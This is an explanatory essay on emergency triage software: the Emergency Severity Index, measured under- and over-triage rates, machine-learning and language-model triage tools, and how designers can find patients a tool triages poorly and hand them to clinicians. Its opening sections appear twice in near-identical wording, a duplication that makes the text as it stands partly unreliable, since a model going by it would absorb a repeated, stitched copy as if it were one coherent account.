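# Emergency department triage software that hands difficult cases to clinicians

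## Emergency triage and software that recommends a level

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care when they arrive at a hospital's emergency department. Departments often have more patients than their beds and staff can handle, so a nurse has to decide who can safely wait. Researchers and companies have built software that recommends an urgency level based on what the nurse has recorded. Most of these tools recommend a level for every patient, including the kinds of patient for whom their recommendations are unreliable. A designer can instead have the tool withhold its recommendation for those patients and pass them to a clinician, provided there is some way to identify them in advance.

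The triage nurse works fast and with little information. The nurse looks at the patient's colour and breathing, feels the pulse and skin, and asks about the current problem, past illnesses and medicines. The nurse usually also measures heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature, then assigns a triage level. A patient who is visibly collapsing goes straight to a treatment room, where the team takes these measurements.

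### The Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level triage scale on which 1 is most urgent and 5 is least. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998, and 94% of US emergency departments use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The handbook presents the current version of the scale, the fifth, as four questions that the nurse answers in order.

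Question A is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, adrenaline or a blood transfusion. If so, the patient is level 1. Question B is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient is level 2. Level 2 includes patients with chest pain that could be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, fever while on chemotherapy, or active suicidal intent.

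Everyone else is presumed stable, and their level depends instead on question C, which asks how many types of resource they will need before a doctor can decide where they go next. Patients who need two or more types are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Two different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Examinations and prescriptions don't count. Question D is a safety check on the vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse should consider moving them to a more urgent level.

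One of the handbook's cases is a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. She doesn't need immediate lifesaving treatment but will need several kinds of test, which points to level 3. The nurse then finds that her heart rate is 120, her breathing rate is 22 and her blood pressure is 92/50, and moves her up to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. An alert nurse could have assigned level 2 at question B, since possible ectopic pregnancy is on the list of high-risk situations. Another woman in the handbook, aged 34 and also with abdominal pain, has a heart rate of 102 and stays at level 3. Her heart rate is also over the limit, but only slightly, and everything else is normal. Nurses have to use their judgment in such cases, and their judgments differ. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses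 were about 43% accurate on question B.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference level, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. The reference level is the level that the people running a test treat as correct. It can be the level the original nurse assigned, the level chosen by experts who review the record, or a level worked out later from what happened to the patient. The choice of reference level greatly affects the results.

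Under-triage and over-triage harm different people. An under-triaged patient waits while their illness gets worse, and the damage can be permanent. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, because the over-triaged patient takes a bed or a doctor's attention that a sicker person needed, and the department gets more crowded. A single case of over-triage usually does little harm, but there are a great many cases.

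*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined how many patients were assigned the wrong triage level in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Because there were too many records to review by hand, five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that infer the right level from the care each patient later received. They ranked interventions in four classes, with lifesaving treatment in the first hour at the top. A level 3 patient who needed anything from the top two classes counted as under-triaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged. Pairs of clinicians then checked 200 records without seeing the rules' results, and their judgments matched those results in 96% of cases.

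By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low largely because few emergency patients are critically ill. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed an intervention from the top two classes. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and after adjustment Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients. The risk was about 30% higher for people taking insulin or sulfonylureas (diabetes drugs that can push blood sugar dangerously low).

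These rates deserve some caution because the study's rules rely on hindsight and do not always match the scale. The handbook puts a suicidal patient at level 2 whatever tests follow, yet the rules count any level 2 patient who uses fewer than two resources as over-triaged. Sax and colleagues also counted admission to the cardiac catheterisation unit within an hour as a lifesaving intervention, so a level 2 patient admitted there that quickly counted as under-triaged. The current handbook, however, says that catheterisation of a patient with stable circulation is no reason for level 1. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the rules themselves, and a vendor's under-triage rate is comparable with the nurses' 3.3% only if both were measured with the same rules.

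The study also covers version 4 of the ESI and cautions against applying its results to version 5. Later figures exist for particular groups. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, applied criteria based on version 5 to 74,564 behavioural-health visits by children at 15 US departments and found 57% over-triaged and 8% under-triaged. The yardstick problem is acute here because nurses put most of these children at level 2, as the handbook recommends for anyone who is a danger to themselves or others. The study counted level 2 as too urgent if the child's vital signs, pain and consciousness were unremarkable and the child got no emergency medication. For children in general, the most comparable figures are from version 4. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*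 drew on the same 21 Kaiser hospitals, and MDedge reported its results as 34.1% correct, 58.5% over-triaged and 7.4% under-triaged.

Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 stays at one US academic centre from 2011 to 2019. The outcome was death, or intensive care within 24 hours. Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of patients aged 18 to 64 with the same ESI level.

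Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the earlier rules to 5,929 adults with one of three time-sensitive diagnoses to see how under-triage affected their care. In aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, under-triaged patients waited 46.1 minutes for a CT order, compared with 37.2 for correctly triaged patients, and 48.3 minutes for a drug to slow the heart, compared with 30.7. They also spent about an hour longer in the department, which matters because earlier studies put mortality at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after onset when the tear is near the heart. In bleeding around the brain, under-triaged patients had a scan ordered only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically, but they received blood-pressure drugs 33.3 minutes later.

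In the third condition, a major heart attack, triage accuracy made almost no difference. All 21 departments had a protocol under which nurses obtain a heart tracing at once for suspected cases, whatever their triage level. I think this is the study's most useful result for designers of triage tools, because it suggests that a well-chosen rule that applies regardless of triage level can protect patients who are assigned the wrong level.

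## Emergency triage and software that recommends a level

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients arriving at a hospital's emergency department by how urgently they need care. Departments often have more patients than their beds and staff can handle, so a nurse has to decide who can safely wait. Researchers and companies have built software that recommends an urgency level based on what the nurse has recorded. Most of these tools recommend a level for every patient, including the kinds of patient for whom their recommendations are unreliable. A designer can instead have the tool withhold its recommendation for those patients and pass them to a clinician, provided there is a way to identify them in advance.

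The triage nurse works fast and with little information. The nurse looks at the patient's colour and breathing, feels the pulse and skin, asks about the current problem, past illnesses and medicines, and usually measures heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature. Then the nurse assigns a triage level. A patient who is visibly collapsing goes straight to a treatment room, where the team takes these measurements.

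### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US departments use the ESI and presents the current fifth version as four questions that the nurse answers in order.

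Question A is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, adrenaline or a blood transfusion. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, question B is whether the patient is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. Patients who meet any of these criteria are level 2. High-risk situations include chest pain that could be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, fever in someone on chemotherapy, and active suicidal intent.

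The nurse presumes that all other patients are stable, and their level now depends on Question C, which asks how many types of resource they will need before a doctor can decide where they go next. Patients who need two or more types are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Two different blood tests count as one type, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Examinations and prescriptions don't count. Question D is a safety check on vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse should reconsider the level and perhaps move the patient to a more urgent one.

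One of the handbook's cases is a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. She doesn't need immediate lifesaving treatment and will probably need several kinds of test, which points to level 3. Then the nurse measures a heart rate of 120, a breathing rate of 22 and a blood pressure of 92/50, and moves her up to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. An alert nurse could have assigned level 2 earlier, at question B, since possible ectopic pregnancy is on the list of high-risk situations. Another woman in the handbook, aged 34 and also with abdominal pain, stays at level 3 because her heart rate of 102 is only just over the limit and her other vital signs are normal. The nurse has to judge whether a slightly high reading matters, and nurses differ. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses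 about 43% accurate at question B.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference level, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. The reference level is whatever the people running a test treat as correct. It can be the level the original nurse gave, the level chosen by experts who review the record, or a level worked out afterwards from what happened to the patient. Results depend heavily on which one is used.

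Under-triage and over-triage harm different people. An under-triaged patient waits while an illness gets worse, and the damage can be permanent. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, because the over-triaged patient takes a bed or a doctor's attention that a sicker person needed, and the department gets more crowded. A single case of over-triage usually does little harm, but there are a great many of them.

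*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often patients were assigned the wrong level, using 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Because there were too many records to review by hand, five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that infer the right level from the care each patient later received. They ranked interventions in four classes, with lifesaving treatment in the first hour at the top. A level 3 patient who needed anything from the top two classes counted as under-triaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged. Pairs of clinicians then checked 200 records without seeing the rules' results, and agreement was 96%.

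By these rules nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low largely because few emergency patients are critically ill. Nurses had given level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed an intervention from the top two classes. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and after adjustment Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients. The risk was about 30% higher for people taking insulin or sulfonylureas (diabetes drugs that can push blood sugar dangerously low).

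These rates deserve some caution because the study's rules rely on hindsight and do not always match the triage scale. The handbook puts a suicidal patient at level 2 whatever tests follow, but the study's rules count a level 2 patient who uses fewer than two resources as over-triaged. Sax and colleagues also counted admission to the cardiac catheterisation unit within an hour as a lifesaving intervention, so a level 2 patient admitted there that quickly counted as under-triaged. The current handbook does not count catheterisation as lifesaving if the patient's circulation is stable. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the study's rules, and a vendor's under-triage rate can be compared with the nurses' 3.3% only if both were calculated with the same rules.

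The study covers version 4 of the ESI, and Sax and her co-authors warn against applying the results to version 5. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, applied criteria based on version 5 to 74,564 behavioural-health visits by children at 15 US departments and found that 57% were over-triaged and 8% under-triaged. These rates depend especially heavily on how the correct level is defined. Nurses put most of these children at level 2, as the handbook recommends for anyone who is a danger to themselves or others. The study counted level 2 as too urgent if the child's vital signs, pain and consciousness were unremarkable and the child got no emergency medication. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* covered children in general at the same 21 Kaiser departments,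 and MDedge reported its results as 34.1% correctly triaged, 58.5% over-triaged and 7.4% under-triaged.

*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 stays at one US academic centre from 2011 to 2019. The outcome was death, or intensive care within 24 hours. At the same ESI level, patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of patients aged 18 to 64.

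Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the earlier rules to 5,929 adults with one of three time-sensitive diagnoses to see how under-triage affected their care. Among patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, those who were under-triaged waited longer than those triaged correctly for a CT order (46.1 minutes against 37.2) and for a beta-blocker order (48.3 minutes against 30.7). They also spent about an hour longer in the department, which is a long time given that, in earlier studies, mortality was 0.5% to 2% for every hour after onset when the tear was near the heart. In bleeding around the brain, under-triage delayed scan orders by only 2.4 minutes, which may not matter clinically, but orders for blood-pressure drugs were delayed by 33.3 minutes.

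In the third condition, a major heart attack, triage accuracy made almost no difference. All 21 departments had a protocol for nurses to get a heart tracing quickly, whatever the patient's triage level. This may be the study's most useful result for designers of triage tools, since it suggests that a good rule that doesn't depend on the triage level can protect patients when that level is wrong.

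### How software arrives at a level

One family of tools starts from risk. A statistical model takes the vital signs, the complaint, the patient's age and perhaps their medical history, and estimates the probability *p* of a bad outcome such as intensive care. It learned to do this from past visits where the outcome is on record. The designers then cut the range of probabilities into levels:

$$\text{level} = \begin{cases} 1 & p \ge t_1 \\ 2 & t_2 \le p < t_1 \\ 3 & t_3 \le p < t_2 \end{cases}$$

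and so on down to 5. The cut-offs are a policy choice. Lowering them moves patients up the scale, which reduces under-triage and adds over-triage.

Triage software is appealing partly because so many patients fall in the middle of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, 50 to 70% of all patients are assigned to level 3, where waits are long. The scale separates these patients from those at levels 4 and 5 mainly by the resources they are expected to need, with little regard to risk. Researchers at Yale have studied one triage tool across three hospitals. Other models learn from the levels that nurses or experts assigned in the past instead of from patient outcomes, so they can also learn the mistakes in those decisions.

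Tyler, Olis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 29 studies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Triage in Hospital Emergency Departments*. In six of them, models separated sicker from less sick patients better than conventional triage did. A model called KATE matched the reference ESI level in 75.7% of cases, against 59.8% for triage nurses and 75.3% for the clinicians in the study. All 29 studies were retrospective, so they show how models perform on old records but not what happens when a nurse uses one during triage.

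The second family uses large language models, which read the nurse's notes or a conversation with the patient and output a level. Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, gave GPT-4 the records of 100 consecutive adults at an Israeli hospital. It put 58 of them at level 2, while a senior physician put 19 there. GPT-4 is now an old model. In a more recent comparison on 1,505 children, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o missed the physician's level by two or more steps in 0.7% of cases, nurses in 1.8% and Grok 3 in 5.0%. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model. The prompt in the Israeli study matters more here, because it told GPT-4 to return only the number, so the model gave levels for all 100 patients without any indication of which were uncertain.

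All of these are tools for department staff. Symptom checkers, by contrast, are used by patients at home or on a phone, usually without a nurse's examination, to find out whether and where to seek care. A 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29% for such tools, though definitions vary between studies. Those rates are weak evidence of how a department tool performs. Handover also differs, because a department tool can pass a case to a clinician a few steps away.

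### A level for every patient

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, returns a category for every input it receives. Suppose a triage model assigns a probability to each of the five ESI levels and displays the most likely level. For one patient it puts 94% on level 2. For the next it puts 36% on level 2, 34% on level 3 and the rest on the other levels. The nurse sees "ESI 2" both times, though by the model's estimate the second patient is almost as likely to be able to sit in the waiting room as to be at high risk. The probabilities may also be wrong. A heart rate of 150 is normal in a six-month-old baby and alarming in an adult, but a model trained only on adults will still assign the baby a level, possibly with a probability of 94%.

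Instead of recommending a level, the tool can escalate the case, which means passing the patient to a clinician to judge. Computer scientists also call this deferral, abstention or rejection. Patients who get a recommendation are answered cases, and their share of all patients is the answer rate. If 1,000 people arrive and the tool recommends a level for 850, its answer rate is 85%. GPT-4's answer rate in the Israeli test was 100%.

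To decide whom to escalate, most designs need a confidence score, a number for each patient that should be higher when the recommendation is more likely to be right. Confidence differs from risk, because a model can be as confident that one patient is in great danger as it is that another has a sprained ankle. The patients to escalate are those whose level is uncertain, such as the 72-year-old in the ESI handbook with an infected cat bite and advanced lung disease. Her fast breathing and low oxygen could come from the lung disease alone, or they could be signs of early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that her steroids may be masking. The handbook puts her at level 2, but a model could plausibly choose either that level or a less urgent one.

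A score that ranks patients correctly can still give misleading percentages. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 200 recommendations an 80% chance of being right, about 160 should be right. Tyler and colleagues warn that overconfident output can put patients at risk. A tool can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group, much as the same ESI level carried about twice the risk in Nguyen's oldest patients.

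The reason to withhold a doubtful level, rather than show it with a warning, is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what the machine does not flag. A busy nurse who sees a doubtful "3" may settle on 3, and experimenters have tested how far clinicians rely on this kind of advice. But without a suggested level, clinicians must assess the patient unaided, and in the Kaiser data, nurses working without such a tool assigned level 3 or a less urgent level to about a third of the patients who needed critical interventions. Escalation helps only if clinicians do better than the tool on the patients it hands them.

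## Measuring which patients the tool triages well enough

A tool can escalate the right patients only if its designers know which patients it triages badly. The competence boundary separates patients the tool has been shown to triage to an agreed standard from all other patients. To find it, the designers write down what the tool is for, choose a reference level, decide how much error they can accept, divide patients into groups and test the tool on each group. A group is outside the boundary if the tool fails on it or if the test included too few of its patients to tell.

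### Intended use

The intended use specifies which patients the tool is for, what information it receives, and who reads its recommendation. For example, the tool might triage only adults who walk in, using the complaint and vital signs the nurse has already entered, and show its recommendation only to the triage nurse. Children and ambulance patients would then be excluded before any testing starts.

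The definition has to be based on facts that staff know when the patient arrives. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* excluded all patients at the two most urgent levels of the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale (KTAS), which runs from 1 to 5 like the ESI. The researchers warn against applying their results to critically ill patients. The warning is fair, but a department could hardly follow it, because a nurse who already knows that a patient isn't level 1 or 2 has done the most important part of triage.

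The test patients also have to resemble the patients the tool will triage. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026), Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues built three models from recorded conversations between nurses and patients in Lille. Only 657 of the department's 73,236 visits had a usable recording, and fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings. The recorded patients were slightly less urgent than the rest, probably because nurses recorded in calmer moments. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform when the department is crowded.

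### The reference level

The easiest reference level to obtain is the one the original nurse assigned, since it is already in every record. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, used it for 74,170 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea, more than any panel of experts could have reviewed.

Using the nurse's level as the reference is circular, because the nurse can never be wrong and every disagreement counts against the tool. Suppose a tool and the nurses give the same level to 70 of 100 elderly patients with vague complaints, and different levels to the other 30. The tool scores 70% and the nurses score 100%. If experts review the 30 disagreements and side with the tool in 20 and the nurse in 10, the tool does better than the nurses on these patients and should triage them. If the experts' split is the reverse, the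 tool should escalate them. The scores against the nurse's level are the same in both cases, so they cannot help a designer decide who should handle these patients.

In the Korean data, the language model that Lee and colleagues trained gave level 4 to four children and young people whom nurses had put at level 1. Three were toddlers with vomiting, poor oral intake or a cut foot, and their recorded temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure were stable. The nurse may have seen something alarming that never reached the record, chosen the wrong level or mistyped it. Whatever the reason, each case counts as a dangerous failure of the model if the nurse's level is the reference.

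Some researchers check a sample of cases to support using the nurse's triage level as the reference standard. The chatbot study on non-critical patients cites a nurse error rate of 14.7% from earlier work. In that study, physicians classified 50 randomly chosen cases, and their agreement with the nurses was high. But a random sample of 50 will mostly be ordinary patients, so it provides little evidence about whether nurses are right on the hard cases, where a designer most needs to know.

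Expert review avoids this circularity. In Lille, three senior emergency physicians each read the transcript, vital signs and demographic details and assigned a level on the French triage scale. They did not know the nurse's level, the models' output or what later happened to the patient. Blinding to the outcome matters because a reviewer who knows that a patient died can find warning signs in almost any record. The physicians initially disagreed on 155 of the 657 cases (23.6%). Their kappa was 0.72, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled the disputed cases by discussion and majority vote.

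Those 155 cases are worth keeping on file because when three experienced doctors disagree about the same record, a tool's "error" may only be a minority opinion. Their disagreement also gives a designer good reason to send similar patients to a clinician. Reviewers see only the record, however, and not the patient's colour or how hard the patient is breathing.

In the Lille results, the published counts at each triage level are identical for the nurses and the expert panel, although the nurses reportedly agreed poorly with the panel. A mix-up in the data or the table seems more likely than errors cancelling out exactly at every level, so the comparison with nurses is unreliable. The best model's 90.0% exact agreement is also suspect. Lansiaux and colleagues report perfect accuracy on the 526 training cases and about 50% on the 131 validation cases, and averaging those over all 657 patients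 gives almost exactly 90%. If that is how the figure was calculated, the 50% is a better guide to how the model would perform on new patients. Any test of which patients the tool triages well enough has to use patients whose data were not used in training.

A third option is to judge triage by outcomes such as death or intensive care. These do not depend on anyone's opinion at triage, so a tester can score the nurse and the tool on equal terms, and large databases already record them. The usual objection, stated in *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine*, is that triage is not meant to predict outcomes. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once but may go home the same day, which makes a correct level 1 look like over-triage. Good triage can also prevent the outcome that would have proved it right. And these outcomes are too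 rare and too severe to distinguish level 4 from level 5.

How an outcome is defined can change the results enormously. Wyatt, Markussen and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients*, counted a patient as over-triaged only if staff assigned one of the two most urgent levels and then discharged the patient from the emergency department. They found 29 such patients in about 510,000 records from two Norwegian hospitals. The Kaiser rules, which look at how many resources a patient used, classed 28.9% of visits as over-triaged. The rates differ by a factor of thousands, which is surely too much to attribute to differences in accuracy between Norwegian and Californian nurses.

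Combining all three makes sense for most designers. They can compare the tool's levels with the nurses' to find where the tool differs from current practice, then have experts review those disagreements blind. The disagreements are enough to show whether the tool or the nurses do better, because when the two agree, they are both right or both wrong. To learn how often the tool is wrong, the experts also need to review a random sample of the agreements, since a tool that learned from nurses may repeat their mistakes. Outcomes provide a safety check on the tool, the nurses and the experts, so any case in which a patient died or went to intensive care after a recommendation of level 4 or 5 deserves a review.

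### How much error to accept

The designers should decide how much error is tolerable before they see any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to set the limit just above the tool's error rate. They need separate limits for under-triage and over-triage, because a tool can achieve a low rate of one by allowing a high rate of the other.

Lee and colleagues compared their language model with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that received only structured fields such as vital signs and the recorded complaint. On 14,832 test visits, XGBoost matched the nurse's level in 69.4% of cases and the language model in 58.6%. But XGBoost assigned level 4 or 5 to 143 patients whose reference level was 1 or 2, compared with 97 for the language model. The language model over-triaged more often, in 26.6% of cases compared with 14.5% for XGBoost. The better choice depends on the limits a department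 has set.

The wording of the limit matters as much as the number. Those 97 serious misses are 0.65% of all visits but 5.8% of the 1,669 patients who were at level 1 or 2. For level 1 alone, the language model gave level 4 or 5 to 4 of 251 patients, or 1.6%. It gave about 62% of those 251 patients some level less urgent than 1. A vendor could accurately report the same model's under-triage on the same set of patients as 0.65%, 1.6%, 5.8% or 62%.

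A usable limit therefore specifies which patients it covers and how large an error counts. For example, it might allow no more than 1% of patients whose reference level is ESI 1 to get level 3 or a less urgent level. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two versions of a patient-facing language-model tool on 10,030 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Both versions would fail the 1% limit. The better version gave 67.1% of ESI 1 patients a less urgent level, but this was nearly always level 2, and only 1.9% got level 3 or a less urgent level. The other version, to which the researchers had added triage rules, gave level 3 or a less urgent level to 45.1%.

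A fixed limit ignores the clinicians' own errors, so a tool with a 1% limit could hand over patients whom it triages better than the clinicians do. Where expert review makes the comparison possible, the designers should check both whether the tool is within the limit and whether it does worse than the clinicians on the same group. If the tool exceeds the limit but still makes fewer errors than the triage nurses, it should not hand those patients to the nurses, and the department may need a senior doctor or a fixed protocol for that group.

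### Why an AUC does not locate the boundary

Published studies of triage models often report one number for the whole population, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

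Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage in adults, with critical care or deterioration as the outcome, and got an AUC of 0.874. The studies varied a great deal, and a new study's AUC would probably fall between 0.803 and 0.922 (the prediction interval). In four studies that compared an AI model directly with another method, the AI model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. The models ranked patients well, but Ashour and El-Banna warn that these figures do not establish that the models are better at the cut-offs a department would use. The studies reported too little about calibration and errors at particular thresholds, and few had tested their models on outside data. The review's estimate of 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more false alarms, was projected from assumed thresholds rather than observed.

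An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks patients, so it can miss errors in triage levels, which depend on where each patient falls relative to a cut-off. Suppose a tool gives level 2 to anyone with an estimated risk of 10% or more, and its estimate for every patient over 80 is half the true risk. An 84-year-old with a true risk of 16% gets an estimate of 8% and goes to level 3. The tool under-triages many patients over 80 but still ranks them perfectly among themselves, so even an AUC calculated for that group alone would not reveal this. The overall AUC might hardly fall, because most of the comparisons behind it involve younger patients, and many of those are easy, such as a patient in shock against one with a sore throat.

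*Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, an older study, reports an AUC of 0.875 for a model that detects patients in need of critical care, against 0.843 for a reference model. When triage officers used the model's help, 0.9% of cases were mis-triaged, compared with 1.2% under traditional triage. These error rates could not have been calculated from the AUCs, and neither measure identifies which patients were mis-triaged.

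### Dividing patients into groups

Clinicians have a fair idea of what makes a case complex. The patient may have several illnesses or a vague complaint, be very old or very young, be pregnant, speak another language, have a mental illness, or arrive in a condition that prevents the nurse from getting a full set of vital signs. These groups are a good place to start, but they reflect what people find hard, and a tool may fail on other patients.

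The presenting complaint has the best support so far. In the tests by Heerschap and colleagues, the better version under-triaged 13.1% of all cases, 14.2% of trauma cases and 26.3% of acute neurological cases. The version with added rules under-triaged 29.8% of all cases, 48.6% of trauma cases and 58.3% of acute neurological cases. Trauma seems to be a weak spot only for the version with added rules, although both versions read the same cases. If a nurse assigned the reference levels, as is usual in such records, some of these errors may be the nurse's.

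In two studies of related systems, triage errors varied by complaint, which a single average would have hidden. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* found that the complaint was the strongest predictor of disagreement between the app and the reference, with over-triage of 73.0% for low back pain and 72.1% for headache. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* examined an ambulance service's telephone protocol and found over-triage above 90% for abdominal pain, back pain, falls and psychiatric problems, and under-triage above 10% for allergic reactions, diabetic problems, heart problems and overdoses.

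Age also matters, though less. In the self-triage study, each extra year of age raised the odds of under-triage by 1.5%, which compounds to about 80% over forty years. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose emergency patients, found that scores fell steadily with age in all four systems but varied little by race, sex or language. The scoring may explain part of the decline, because older patients have more diagnoses per visit and a model must match the whole set. *Unsupervised Clustering of 41,728 Emergency Department Visits* notes that triage scales are less consistent for elderly patients and children, so a tool's apparent error in those groups includes some inconsistency in the nurses' reference ratings.

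A tool can also fail on cases that look simple. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of a consumer product on written cases. None of the product's 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, under-triaged the patient. Worsening asthma, a common illness with an obvious complaint, accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged emergency responses in the main test. In its explanations, the model identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The usual labels for complexity would have missed the relevant group, which was patients whose urgency depends on how their illness is progressing.

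Designers can therefore also use the data to find groups. Wyatt and colleagues offer an early method, which they applied to triage by hospital staff rather than by software. They took patients who turned out to be severely ill, defined as dying within 24 hours or going straight to intensive care, an operating theatre or coronary angiography. They trained a model to predict which of these patients staff had under-triaged, then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each piece of information raised or lowered a given prediction. The strongest predictor at both hospitals was the clinical department responsible for the patient, and orthopaedic patients stood out. At Trondheim, late-night arrival also raised the predicted chance of under-triage.

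The orthopaedic finding shows why a clinician has to inspect any group such a method finds. The researchers note that a patient with a broken ankle may go directly to theatre without ever having been in danger, so the outcome definition may have created the group. Their data also lacked presenting symptoms and vital signs, and at Trondheim the second model could barely separate under-triaged patients from the rest, with an AUC of about 0.61. To apply the method to a triage tool, a designer would replace the staff's errors with the tool's errors and use only information available at triage. Any group the search finds is a hypothesis that needs testing on new patients.

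Missing vital signs are easier to study than pregnancy because a tester can take complete records, delete the blood pressure or oxygen saturation, run the tool again and count how often the triage level changes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) included missing data as a condition in their tests of language models for triage. Pregnancy can't be tested by deleting data, so a designer will have to collect records from enough pregnant patients or exclude them from the group the tool triages.

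### Changing one detail in the record

If a tool does badly on psychiatric patients, the group test alone cannot show why. Their illnesses may be harder to assess, or the words "psychiatric history" may be enough to lower their priority. Testers can separate these causes by changing only one detail in a record.

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested three open-source language models on a large scale in a study for *npj Digital Medicine*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated. Each model had to choose who should go first, and all three picked the patient who later deteriorated at rates well above chance.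 The researchers then added details such as age, substance use, mental health or past visits, and checked whether the choices changed.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of added detail. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from the patient who later deteriorated, and the effect was harmful in every model and dataset. Mentioning a psychiatric history turned the choice the same way in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. Results varied a lot between models, so a department can't assume they apply to a different tool.

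Alexander also reports that stigmatising wording worsened results by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more than neutral wording of the same idea. This is harder to interpret because the paired descriptions in two published examples differ in fact as well as tone. One contrasts an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and the other contrasts treated opioid use disorder with heroin injected that day. A model that responds differently to them is not necessarily reacting to stigma, although lowering the priority of the sicker patient is a failure either way. The test also asked for a choice between two patients. A tool that assigns triage levels might be less sensitive to wording, because a small change in estimated risk can reverse a close ranking without moving either patient across a cut-off.

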